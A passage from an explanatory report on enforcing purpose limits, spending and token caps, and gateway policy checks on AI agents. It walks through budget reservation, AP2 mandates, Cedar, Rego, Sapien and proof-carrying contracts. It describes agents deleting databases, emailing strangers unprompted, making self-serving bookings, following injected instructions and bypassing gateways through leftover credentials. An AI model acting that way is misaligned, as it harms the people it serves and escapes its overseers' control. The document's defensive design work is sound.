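If the statement changes a row, the worker has its 500 euros and may pay. If it changes nothing, the worker refers the application to an official. The first worker leaves 400 euros, which is too little for any of the other five. That could still cover a later application for 300 euros, so the contract should specify whether a smaller request may overtake those already waiting.

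A dropped connection can also leave it unclear whether a payment went out. Releasing the reservation could then let the office overspend, and trying again could pay the applicant twice. The worker should keep the reservation and look up the payment in the payment system by its reference number. The payment system should not make two payments with the same number.

### Costs that arrive late

The office knows the size of a grant before it pays, but it doesn't know how many tokens a model call will use until the call returns. Ye and Tan acknowledge that their monitor therefore can't stop a single call from exceeding the budget, though it can block the calls that follow.

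The overshoot grows with the number of calls under way. Say the office has one token left in its budget when it starts six calls, each of which may use up to 8,000:

```
Possible use:        6 × 8,000 = 48,000
Possible overshoot:  48,000 − 1 = 47,999
```

Reservation works here too, provided each call has an upper limit. The office can count the tokens it sends and set a maximum length for the reply. It then reserves the sum of the two and releases whatever the call doesn't use. With 30,000 tokens left, three calls of up to 8,000 could start at once, leaving 6,000. If one of them used only 3,000, the other 5,000 would return to the budget and a fourth call could start.

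The method depends on the provider. The length limit has to cover every token the provider charges for, including any that the model uses for reasoning before it answers. Each automatic retry needs its own reservation. Ye and Tan want providers to let customers reserve tokens with a guaranteed limit and cancel a reply partway through. Some research systems go further and require a machine-checked proof, before a step runs, that it fits the budget.

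Reserving for the worst case also leaves part of the budget idle. If most calls use 3,000 tokens, reserving 8,000 for each makes some work wait unnecessarily. For caps on money, the office can usually avoid this by reserving the exact amount once the agent has decided on it.

### Budgets for sub-agents

Agents often pass work to other agents, and a cap on the first agent does little to limit total use if each helper gets a fresh budget. Ye and Tan require that the budgets an agent hands out add up to no more than its own. The same rule applies when a helper hands out part of its share.

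They suggest holding back 10 to 15 percent of the total and dividing the rest equally, by expected workload, or according to what the sub-agents request. Suppose the grant office has 2,000,000 tokens a day, keeps 10 percent in reserve, and expects checking documents to take twice as much work as writing letters:

| Share | Tokens per day | Per application, at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Document agent | 1,200,000 | 24,000 |
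| Letter agent | 600,000 | 12,000 |
| Reserve | 200,000 | – |

The two agents together can use 36,000 tokens per application, so the reserve covers five extra applications on a busy day. Part of the reserve may be needed for an orderly shutdown. If the document agent finishes after using only 900,000 tokens, its remaining 300,000 go back into the common pool, which then holds 500,000.

Total token use can exceed the cap even when the sub-agents' shares fit within it. If the document agent had six calls open when it reached its limit, it could exceed its share by nearly 48,000 tokens. The reserve would cover that here, but only if nobody had already used it for extra applications. So the office needs to keep the shares within the total and also require each sub-agent to set aside tokens from its share before it calls the model.

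### What the experiments found

Ye and Tan tested their contracts in four experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, which are now old models. "Contracted" runs had explicit limits, and the agent was usually told how much of its budget was left.

| Experiment | Design | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | One agent wrote code and another tested it. Each of 70 problems ran with a contract (50,000 tokens, 3 rounds) and without one (no token limit, 6 rounds). | Average tokens fell from 34,606 to 3,461, or 90%. Variance fell 525-fold. Success fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. |
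| Research pipeline | Three agents researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. The contract allowed 100,000 tokens in all, plus limits such as 6 web searches. | The budgets handed out never exceeded the total. The monitor halted one agent that had used 56,000 of its 40,000 tokens. |
| Strategy modes | Agents solved 50 logic puzzles with no, low or medium reasoning effort and time limits of 30, 60 or 90 seconds. | Success was 70%, 76% and 86%. Timeouts were 26%, 14% and 10%. |
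| Crisis communication | One agent handled 24 urgent scenarios, with or without a quality threshold and a limit on rounds. | The contract cut tokens by 23%, with no significant difference in quality. |

The token cap probably caused little of the 90 percent reduction. Contracted runs used 3,461 tokens on average, about 7 percent of what the cap allowed. The contracted agents also had half as many rounds available, a limit of six model calls, and regular reminders of their budget. The experiment changed all of these together, so it can't show which one caused the reduction. Rounds fell by 43 percent and model calls by half, so the average call must also have become much shorter, perhaps because of the reminders.

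The standard deviation fell 23-fold, from about 73,000 tokens to about 3,200. The 525-fold drop in variance exaggerates the change because variance squares each deviation from the average. Without a contract, the standard deviation was twice the average, so much of the total tokens used must have come from a few very large runs, which are the ones a budget owner would care about.

Agents with a contract solved 37 of the 70 problems, compared with 42 for agents without one. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. An office should test whether its caps reduce the agent's accuracy as well as its cost.

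The research pipeline's "zero violations" result is weaker than it appears, because the software checked the sum of the budgets whenever it handed one out, so a violation would have meant a bug. The agent that used 56,000 tokens is more informative, because its limit didn't stop it until it was 40 percent over. If the system had reserved 10 percent of its 100,000 tokens, that overrun would have exceeded the reserve by 6,000 tokens.

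Quality scores from language-model judges also varied less in the pipeline with contracts, with a standard deviation of 1.75 against 9.07 without them. Most of that gap comes from one disastrous run without a contract, and excluding it reduces the difference in variance from about 27-fold to 1.4-fold. Similarly, in the crisis experiment, an agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything. Both failures support a limit on rounds, which stops an agent that makes no progress.

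### Signed spending limits

The caps described so far depend on the office's own software. When an agent buys something from an outside company, the seller and the card issuer also need evidence that someone authorised the purchase and set a limit.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to provide such evidence. It has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, where, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on the standard continues. AP2 covers purchases, so it doesn't suit the grants themselves. But suppose the office lets its agent buy translations of applicants' documents, for up to 40 euros each and 400 euros in all. In the version described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, such purchases work like this:

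1. The agent drafts an "open mandate", a file that sets out the limits. A trusted screen, which may not use a language model, shows it to an official for approval. The signed mandate names the agent's public key, so only that agent can use it.
2. The agent chooses a translation, and the seller signs the order with its price.
3. The agent signs a "closed mandate" for that seller, amount and order.
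4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the closed mandate with the limits in the open one. The card network may do the same. If everything fits, the agent receives a payment token.
5. The seller checks a separate pair of mandates for the order itself. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order, and both return signed receipts.

The limits for the translations would look roughly like this:

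```json
"constraints": [
  {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 4000},
  {"type": "payment.allowed_payees",
   "allowed": [{"id": "seller_1", "name": "City Translations"}]},
  {"type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
   "frequency": "ON_DEMAND", "max_occurrences": 10},
  {"type": "payment.budget", "currency": "EUR", "max": 400.00}
]
```

A cap has to be written in the right unit, which AP2's *Payment Mandate* doesn't always make clear. It defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents, so 40 euros is 4000, but its own example gives 100.50. It doesn't state a unit for the total budget, where the example is 1000.00. A drafter who assumed cents and wrote 40000 for a budget of 400 euros could authorise 40,000 euros.

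A signature proves that nobody has altered the limits since they were signed, but not always that the official signed them, because AP2 also accepts mandates signed by an agent provider on a trusted list. An office that wants to limit its provider should insist on signing with its own key.

The total budget needs a running count of earlier payments, so the six workers' problem applies here too. AP2 requires the agent's side to avoid signing overlapping mandates, and its *Implementation Considerations* suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* says the wallet, network and payment processor "may" reject overlaps but doesn't require them to. This is odd, because the same document treats every agent as a potential attacker. If the provider's code is faulty, two purchases could go through on a mandate meant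 for one.

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) examined this weakness at eBay before version 0.2. The paper's verifier records each mandate's unique number in a single uninterruptible step and rejects any second use. It also checks that the task, agent, seller and type of action match those in the mandate. In a simulation, it stopped every attack tested, with an average delay of 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second. A verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none, as expected, because it could not detect reuse.

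Version 0.2 ties a mandate to an order and to the agent's key, which should make the mandate much harder to redirect. Rejecting a second use is still optional. The eBay design marks a mandate as used before the payment goes through, so if the payment fails, a retry with the same mandate will fail too.

AP2 doesn't yet cover delegation from one agent to another. If the grant agent used a sub-agent to buy translations, the office would have to divide the 400 euros in its own software.

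### Adoption in late 2026

The card networks have their own schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces card numbers with tokens and checks that the buyer has authorised the agent, while its Verifiable Intent records what the buyer wanted. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard's chief executive said the market was in its "early days", with purchases by agents growing every week but not yet significant overall.

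Visa (2026) announced in November that more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets had joined its Agentic Ready programme, along with more than 140 payment companies, sellers and other participants on the receiving side. These figures count companies in a testing programme and don't measure how much agents spend. The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance* does mention live purchases processed by the payment company Worldline in several European countries, and a pilot in which agents paid approved invoices through suppliers' websites.

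In July, the software vendor Lumar rated adoption of AP2 as "early pilots" in its tracker, *AP2*. PYMNTS expects that no single protocol will win, according to *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026). The grant office should therefore keep its caps in its own payment gateway and treat a signed mandate as a second check wherever a seller accepts one.

### What a cap can't express

A cap limits how many times an act can be done, regardless of what the acts add up to. Suppose the office lets each account open 50 applicants' files a day. An official who opens 50 files every working day will have read all 1,000 of the month's applications after 20 days, and could build a fraud score from them without exceeding the limit. A lower cap would slow this down, but it would also slow honest work. The purpose limit has to cover this pattern of use, with rules about which files are open and why.

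A spending cap also doesn't determine who gets the money. The agent could stay within its limits of 500 and 60,000 euros while approving mostly people who apply online in the first week, because their applications arrive before the paper forms. A few applicants could also deliberately use up the day's tokens by uploading hundreds of irrelevant pages, leaving everyone else waiting, which is a good reason to set a token limit per application as well as per day.

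A cap that is too low stops legitimate work. In Ye and Tan's puzzle experiment, agents given 30 seconds ran out of time on 13 of 50 puzzles, while agents given 90 seconds ran out on 5, even though they reasoned for longer. At the grant office, the long cases would come from applicants with three part-time jobs, several debts or a pile of medical letters, who may well be the ones in the greatest hardship.

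The office can choose a level by logging normal use for a month before it enforces anything. If 99 percent of applications need fewer than 36,000 tokens, a cap at that level would interrupt about ten applications a month, few enough for officials to finish by hand. The agent should pass on the work it has done, and the interruption shouldn't count as a refusal. If interruptions later rise to 50 a month, the office should check, before changing the cap, whether the agent has started to loop or the applications have become more complicated.

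## Checking each action before it runs

Purpose limits and caps only work if something can stop the agent between its decision and the payment. Most designs do this in four steps. Suppose the grant agent decides to approve 620 euros:

1. The agent proposes a call, such as `approve_grant(application=4711, amount_cents=62000)`. It has no password for the payment system, so the call is only a request.
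2. The enforcement point, here a gateway between the agent and its tools, intercepts the call and gathers the facts that the rules need, such as which agent is asking.
3. The policy engine tests the call against the rules and returns allow, deny or refer.
4. The gateway acts on the result and logs the call, the facts, the version of the rules and the decision.

The log should record the facts behind each decision as well as the decision. If an entry contains only "denied", nobody can later tell whether the rule was wrong or someone entered the applicant's rent incorrectly.

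### Why the check sits outside the model

The model can't pay anyone by itself, so the office can put the check in the software that reads the model's output and calls the payment tool. If the model checked its own actions instead, whatever led it to propose a bad payment could also lead it to approve one. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a gateway for agents, and its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor, because models don't reliably distinguish commands from data.

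In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list agents that have emptied users' inboxes, deleted production databases and attacked outside infrastructure. Such failures can happen without an attacker. When a search returned "not found", one web-browsing agent collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. A gateway applies the same rule whether an agent has been tricked or is improvising, so it doesn't need to distinguish between them.

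Asking a person to approve every action would also keep the model from making the decision, but AWS warns that people tire of approving things. Checks inside each tool are harder to get around than a prompt, but an auditor has to read every tool's code to find them. The grant office could manage that with its three tools, but a company with hundreds couldn't.

### How Cedar and Rego decide

Cedar is an open-source policy language developed by AWS. It is also the language of Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which checks agents' tool calls at a gateway and, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), left its preview stage in March. A Cedar rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope (who is acting, which action, on what) and usually a condition. The 500-euro cap could look like this:

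```cedar
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Grants__approve_grant",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the office's gateway>"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "grant_agent"
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Grants__approve_grant",
  resource
) when { context.input.amount_cents > 50000 };
```

The role comes from a signed login token that the model can't alter. The amount comes from the model's own call, which is safe here because the payment tool pays exactly that amount. Officials approve larger grants in the case system, so the second rule doesn't affect them.

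According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the Cedar engine denies any request that no permit rule matches, which is called default deny. It also denies any request that a forbid rule matches, even if a permit rule matches too.

| Request from the grant agent | Does a permit rule match? | Does a forbid rule match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 480 euros | Yes | No | Allow |
| Approve 620 euros | Yes | Yes | Deny |
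| Export files with a tool that no rule mentions | No | No | Deny |

The forbid rule keeps the 500-euro cap in force whatever permissions people add later. If the cap were only in the permit rule, someone could add another permit rule, perhaps for emergency grants, with too wide a condition. The 620 euros would then go through, because one matching permit rule is enough. AWS's *Common policy patterns* uses the same principle for emergencies, with an unconditional forbid rule that shuts off every tool call through the gateway.

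AWS's explanation of Cedar contains a drafting error that the grant office could easily make. The example is meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the printed rule allows only amounts below 500, so it would reject a refund of exactly $500. At the grant office, the same error would reject everyone entitled to the full 500 euros.

AgentCore checks rules for some kinds of error. A drafter can describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. Software then checks that the tools and parameters exist, and uses automated reasoning to look for rules that allow everything or nothing. In one of AWS's examples, a customer would have to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" to get a refund. In another, a rule permitting gold customers' refunds under $100 has no effect because another rule forbids all their refunds under $500.

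The same analysis can compare two versions of the rules. In an AWS example, a discount excludes limited-edition products, and someone changes the exclusion to cover only orders of more than 200 items. The new version allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one blocked, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter. The analysis reports the new version as more permissive. It would also detect a mistaken increase in the grant office's cap from 500 to 5,000 euros. But if the first version already contained the 5,000, there would be no earlier version to compare it with, and a rule that allows some grants and blocks others looks normal. Test cases at 500.00 and 500.01 euros would catch that error, as well as the one in AWS's refund example.

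Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent, works more like a database query. It takes a request and other data as input and can return any value, including "refer":

```rego
package grants

default decision := "refer"

decision := "allow" if {
  input.role == "grant_agent"
  input.action == "approve_grant"
  input.amount_cents <= 50000
}
```

The `default` line sends a request to an official whenever the rule doesn't allow it. Without that line, the result would be undefined, and whoever programmed the gateway would have to decide what to do. Rego also doesn't automatically give prohibitions precedence over permissions. If one rule sets `decision` to "allow" and another sets it to "deny" for the same request, evaluation fails with an error, so the drafter has to write the order of precedence into the rules.

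Cedar can't return "refer", so the gateway should open the referral itself after a denial. If the office left that to the agent, nothing would make the agent do it, and the applicant could wait for weeks without anyone knowing.

Cedar leaves out loops and stored state to keep decisions fast and predictable, so it can't add up the month's grants. Another program has to supply the total. If the agent supplied it in its call, the agent would be reporting its own spending. The office should enforce the monthly cap in the payment database that already reserves the money for each grant.

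### Rules about earlier steps

Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. The office might want the agent to read the application before approving a grant, then pay only into the account named in the application. Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of what earlier calls returned.

Sapien, a research system from Google, lets a policy describe a whole sequence of calls. In its notation, the rule would look roughly like this:

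```
read_application@app .
approve_grant(account=PREDICATE(same_account),
              amount=PREDICATE(within_request))

def same_account(account):
    return account == app.result["account"]

def within_request(amount):
    return amount <= min(500, app.result["requested"])
```

The full stop means "then", and `@app` stores what the first call returned. If text in an uploaded letter leads the agent to try to pay into a different account, the numbers don't match and Sapien denies the call. Other symbols allow repetition, a choice between steps, or two tasks in any order. When the past calls fit the policy in more than one way, the engine tracks each possibility and denies a call only if none of them permits it.

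Tiffany and colleagues designed Sapien for general-purpose assistants, whose proper actions depend on the request. A payment is fine if the user asked for a refund, but not if they asked for a summary of their inbox. A language model writes a new policy for each task. It reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker's email can't influence the policy. The grant agent has only one job, so its engineers could write the policy once and have someone review it.

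Two other features deal with tasks that nobody can fully specify in advance. If the user asks the assistant to "do the tasks on my TODO list", part of the policy can be left blank and be filled in after the assistant fetches the list. Anyone who can edit the list can then widen what the policy allows. A rule can also use a language model to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. An attacker might trick that model into answering yes, but the rest of the policy still applies, so the email can go only to the permitted recipient.

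### Duties and exemptions

Cedar and Rego mostly answer one question: may this action go ahead? Contracts also create duties and exceptions to those duties. Policy languages for this wider range of rules are called deontic, from the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. They have four basic kinds of rule:

| Rule | Example at the grant office |
|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may approve grants. |
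| Prohibition | The agent may not send files to the fraud unit. |
| Obligation | After approving a grant, the agent must post a letter explaining how to appeal. |
| Dispensation | The agent need not post the letter if the applicant has no fixed address and will collect it in person. |

The engine runs outside the language model, as Cedar does, and can check messages between agents as well as tool calls. But it must also track duties after the call that created them has finished. When the agent approves a grant, the engine records that someone owes the applicant a letter. The duty ends when the letter is sent or a dispensation removes the duty. A Rego rule could return "allow, then send a letter", but other software would have to track whether the letter was sent.

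Deontic languages also let the drafter choose how to settle conflicts between rules. The office could specify that data protection law overrides its own rules, or that a specific rule overrides a general one. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission. Some deontic languages can also apply a rule about a category to everything in it. If the office forbids exporting health data and defines a doctor's letter as health data, the ban covers the letter without naming it. In an ordinary engine, the drafter can get a similar result by labelling each type of document, but must remember to label new types.

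The case for using such languages with AI agents still rests on worked examples. These show that drafters can express duties and exemptions that production engines mostly can't, but they don't measure how often a busy official would write one incorrectly. Drafters must also choose the order of precedence, which leaves more room for mistakes than Cedar's single principle does.

### A proof with every call

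A policy engine must itself work out whether to allow a call. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the agent instead attaches a mathematical proof to each call, showing that the call keeps to the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it.

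The main example is a contract between a family and a travel agency, whose agent has to arrange a three-night trip and a visa:

| Part | Term |
|---|---|
| Budget | The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. |
| Passport | Only the designated consulate may receive it. |
| Hotels | Each needs a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. |
| Escrow | The Airlock holds 300 euros, separate from the budget, and pays the agency once the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa granted. |
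| Termination | If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the escrow. |

The agency's agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating and gets 5. A second request returns the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first verdict. Hotel Aurora gets an 8, so the agent can book it for 900 euros.

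Then an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The agent tries but can't prove that the address belongs to the consulate. The Airlock stops both the self-serving booking and the scam without identifying either as such. It also rejects the agent's first claim for the escrow, because the visa is still pending. Once the visa arrives, the agent proves the job is done and the Airlock pays the 300 euros without asking the family.

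For each call, the Airlock writes the statement that the agent has to prove. Leaving out delays, it looks like this:

```
For every state s of the running contract
with View(s) = v and C(s):
    there is some s' with D(i, s, s'), and
    every s' with D(i, s, s') satisfies C(s')
```

C stands for the contract's clauses, v for what the agent can see, and i for the details of the call. D models the tool by listing every state the call might lead to, including half-finished ones. The agent therefore has to prove that the clauses hold in all of those states, even if it can't see all the facts.

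Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book another hotel for up to 700. Under the tool's model, the total could then be anywhere from 900 to 1,600 euros, and simple arithmetic proves that this range is within budget. If the hotel could cost up to 1,200 euros, the total could reach 2,100, which is over budget, so no proof exists even if the hotel would have charged less.

At least one s' must exist. Otherwise, if the model listed no outcome for a call, it would be trivially true that every outcome satisfied the clauses. In the full version, the proof must also hold after a stated number of the Airlock's own checks, because prices and bookings can change while the agent looks for a proof. If the agent takes longer than that, it has to start again from newer information.

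Given the right records, an ordinary policy engine could apply all three of the family's restrictions by comparing a total with 2,000, looking up a recipient in a list and comparing a rating with 7. Proofs are more useful when a clause is too complicated to decide immediately, or when many hidden facts could affect the result. They would add little to the travel contract or the grant office's 500-euro cap.

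### What the proofs depend on

Under its assumptions, the system gives several guarantees for any agent, however malicious:

- The clauses hold at every moment while the contract runs, including halfway through a call.
- If the Airlock starts paying the escrow, the job was done at that moment.
- If the contract has a deadline, payment or termination starts by then.

There is no guarantee that the agent will finish the job or that the bank will complete the transfer.

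The definitions and proofs are also available in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check each step of a mathematical argument. Lean can confirm that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but not that a hotel charges what it promised. There are seven assumptions, shown here with an invented failure at the grant office for each:

| Assumption | How it could fail at the grant office |
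|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs. | A bug lets through a "proof" that 620 is less than 500. |
| The tools' models cover everything that a call can do. | The bank charges a fee that the model leaves out. |
| The contract starts within its limits, and the Airlock's own actions keep it there. | The contract starts in a month when the office has already spent 61,000 euros. |
| The Airlock runs as specified. | Someone changes the amount after the proof check. |
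| The records stay true to the world. | Another program makes payments that never reach the ledger. |
| Keeping to the written clauses gives the parties the protection they want. | The contract caps each grant, and the agent makes two grants of 310 euros to one household. |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock. | The agent also has the office's bank card. |

None of these assumptions concerns the agent's honesty, so the parties can check the system once and then replace the agent without checking everything again. But they still depend on banks, hotels and mail services that never signed the contract. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* recommends that the parties record who is responsible for each assumption, what evidence supports it, and what happens if it fails. It also proposes reusable modules, so that a payment tool and its model can be checked once and used in many contracts.

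The hotel clause needs one more kind of trust, because no formula can define a good hotel. The parties appoint an "expert", here a fixed language model with a fixed prompt, to judge hotels from photos and reviews, and the contract treats its verdict as true. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* acknowledges that a hotel could write its description to win a high rating, and suggests testing experts on borderline and hostile examples before the parties sign.

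The grant office could appoint such an expert to judge hardship. The Airlock would then enforce every verdict exactly, including the mistaken ones, and the applicant would have no part in choosing the expert. Keeping the first verdict prevents the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets a favorable answer, but it could also deny an applicant a second review. The contract would have to require reopening the verdict when the applicant appeals or sends new evidence.

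The design so far covers one agent under one contract and runs calls one at a time. If the office had six workers, they would have to queue at the Airlock. There is also no general method for finding every proof, so the agent might fail to justify a harmless grant in time.

### What checking costs

Checking an action against fixed rules takes almost no time. *AgentWall* (2026) tested a safety layer for agents that run on a personal computer and measured an average of 0.198 milliseconds per decision. The benchmark was small, and in one test the software blocked the deletion of a folder when it should have prompted the user.

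*Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) estimates that its checks take up well below 0.2 percent of total running time, even in a real product, because calls to the model take so much longer. Writing the audit record to a database took a median of 6.34 milliseconds. The permission check took 1.27 milliseconds in a separate test, so writing the record may take longer than the check itself.

Checks by a language model are much slower than fixed checks. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), fixed checks took less than 10 milliseconds for an entire run, while each call to a language-model judge took 1.2 seconds. The system sends only 3.1 percent of actions to the judge, which keeps the average delay to 0.073 seconds per run.

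*PolicyGuard* (2026) has a language model check each call that would change something, such as a customer's booking. In simulated airline customer service, this added 13.0 to 44.8 seconds per task, depending on the model. The extra cost was $0.35 to $0.80 per 50 tasks, or roughly one cent a task.

An applicant who waits days for a decision won't notice another 45 seconds, and the office can afford about ten dollars a month for 1,000 applications. The office should prefer fixed rules for its caps because they give the same result every time, and use the language model only for checks that can't be written as fixed rules.

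A policy can also block legitimate work. Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with no policy and with a simple list of allowed tools on two sets of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in areas such as banking and travel, while Toolathlon has 108 longer ones that use real applications.

| Test | No policy | List of allowed tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: tasks completed, out of 97 | Baseline | 0–2 fewer | 1–5 fewer |
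| AgentDojo: 949 attacks ruled out | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon: tasks completed by four models, 20 tasks each | 45 of 80 | Fewer than 43 | 43 of 80 |
| Toolathlon: 212 attacks ruled out, with one model | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Most security tests plant malicious instructions and count how often the agent follows them. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, then looked for any sequence of permitted calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This tests the policy's protection separately from the model's resistance to tricks. They still assumed that the model had written the initial policy faithfully.

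On Toolathlon, about 75 of the 212 attacks remained possible. The researchers had designed these attacks to abuse the tools that each task needed. One goal was to change a rejection to "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. A policy that lets the agent write the summary can't easily prevent it from writing the wrong conclusion. Likewise, an agent allowed to approve grants of up to 500 euros can give that amount to the wrong applicant.

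Some of the lost tasks failed for trivial reasons. One policy checked for "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". At the grant office, a rule that compares names could block an applicant whose payslip has her maiden name. An official should therefore see every denial that affects an applicant, and someone should count the denials that turn out to be wrong.

There are no comparable figures for *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, which leaves measurements of proof-finding time and completed tasks to future work.

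### Choosing an engine

| Approach | What it can express | Cost | What the office has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar or Rego | Decisions from the facts in one request. Rego can also return "refer". | Typically milliseconds or less per call, plus the work of writing and testing rules | The gateway, the engine and the source of each fact |
| Sapien | The order of steps, and values from earlier calls | A few tasks lost, plus two model calls to write each policy | The same, plus the model that writes the policy |
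| Deontic rules | Duties, exemptions, precedence and categories | Definitions to maintain and duties to track, with little evidence on how well people manage either | The same as for Cedar, plus the definitions and whoever reports that a duty is done |
| *Proof-Carrying Contracts* | Any clause that the parties can state precisely, and payment on completion | A model of every tool and a proof for every call, not yet measured | The proof checker, the Airlock, the tools' models, outside services and any appointed expert |

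The grant office needs little beyond the first row. Cedar or Rego can enforce the list of permitted tools, the ban on refusals by the agent and the 500-euro cap. The payment database can handle the monthly total, and the case system can track deadlines. If the office wants the agent to read an application before approving it, the case system can set a "documents read" field that the rule checks. A deontic engine would make more sense for a hospital group with hundreds of overlapping duties.

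Proofs suit a different situation, where two companies don't trust each other's agents and want a third party to hold the money. They also make sense when one wrong action would cost far more than modelling the tools. The risk of a mistaken 500-euro grant probably doesn't justify that work.

### Ways around the gate

All four approaches work only if the agent has no other way to act. AgentCore's rules apply only to calls that go through its gateway, and Tiffany and colleagues also assume that nothing can bypass their checks. If the grant agent still has an old password for the payment system, even a perfect Cedar rule won't stop the agent from using it. The payment system should therefore accept the agent's payments only with the gateway's key, and the office should cancel any other credentials the agent could reach.

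A very general tool can create the same problem inside the gate. Before testing Sapien, Tiffany and colleagues disabled a Toolathlon tool that could run any Python program, because it gave the agent almost unlimited power. A rule can allow or deny "run this script", but finding out whether the script sends a payment would require analysing its code. The grant agent should have a tool that approves one grant, and no tool that runs arbitrary code.

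The rules also have to be active at the gateway. *Agent Gateway Policy Control Model* (Zhao, Pang and Zhang, 2026), an early proposal to the IETF from the telecoms company China Unicom, distinguishes the policy an operator has configured from the policy a gateway has applied. The gateway would report each policy as pending, active, partially active, stale, failed or withdrawn. Suppose the office lowers its cap from 500 to 400 euros, but only one of its two gateways receives the change. The settings page shows 400, while the second gateway still allows 500. A status of "partially active" would show the office that the new cap was not in force everywhere.

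Zhao and colleagues also recommend that access controls fail closed, which means refusing requests when the gateway can't get information it needs. That makes sense for payments, because an official can still approve an urgent grant by hand. The appeals portal should instead accept the appeal, since a server fault on day 30 shouldn't take away an applicant's right to appeal.

Even a gateway that nothing can bypass can only test the facts that reach it. A forged payslip can pass every rule about income, and a proof that uses the forged figure is still valid. Similarly, if the agent's call includes the field `status="open"`, a rule that tests that field only checks the agent's own claim. For each rule, the drafter should write down where every fact comes from. If the agent is the only source, the gateway should look the fact up in the case system, or refer the case to an official if it can't.

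## Deciding what the provider may see and who can stop the system

The grant office's gateway can stop the agent, but the office owns the gateway and can change its rules. A new manager could rewrite them to let the fraud unit run the agent over a year of bank statements. The contract would still forbid this, and the provider could object as the other party to it. But the provider would first have to find out about the misuse, and would then need some way to end it.

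If the provider reads requests to check what they are for, a software company sees the debts and doctors' letters of 1,000 people a month. If the provider can shut the agent down, a stolen password or a quarrel over an invoice could stop it, and applicants would wait for their rent money. Officials would need 500 hours a month to do the work by hand, at half an hour per application.

### Where the model runs

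The location of the model settles much of this before anyone drafts a clause:

| Deployment | What the provider can observe | What it can update | How it can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's cloud | Requests, files and answers, unless a contract or encryption prevents it. The volume of use in any case. | The model, its filters and its rules, at any time | Disable the account, within minutes |
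| Customer's own servers, connected to the internet | Whatever the software reports back, such as error logs and counts | New versions, once the customer installs them | Refuse to renew a licence key, if the software checks for one |
| Air-gapped system, with no connection to outside networks | Nothing, unless someone carries records out | New versions that someone carries in | An expiry date built in beforehand |
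| Downloaded weights | Nothing | It can publish a new version, which nobody has to use | Go to court |

A customer that moves down the table gains privacy and no longer depends on the provider's servers or goodwill. Each step also makes the provider's purpose limit harder to enforce, until the provider can only threaten to sue.

Instead of relying on the options in the table, the provider can train a model to decline certain tasks. The model will then tend to decline them wherever it runs, even if nobody is monitoring it. But the customer can't easily find out exactly which requests it will refuse, and nobody on site can lift a refusal when there is a good reason to. Someone who has the weights can often remove the restriction with further training.

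The table also shows only what the provider is able to do. Its contract may allow much less.

### Microsoft and a rule it couldn't check

Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its cloud for mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank.

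The files were on Microsoft's own servers, but the company promises its customers that it won't open their content in this kind of investigation. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, neither the company, the law firm it hired (Covington & Burling), nor the firm's technical consultants opened the content. They worked from Microsoft's business records, including financial statements and internal messages. These records supported parts of the report, with evidence that the ministry used AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands.

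On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft president Brad Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources outside the company had information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments.

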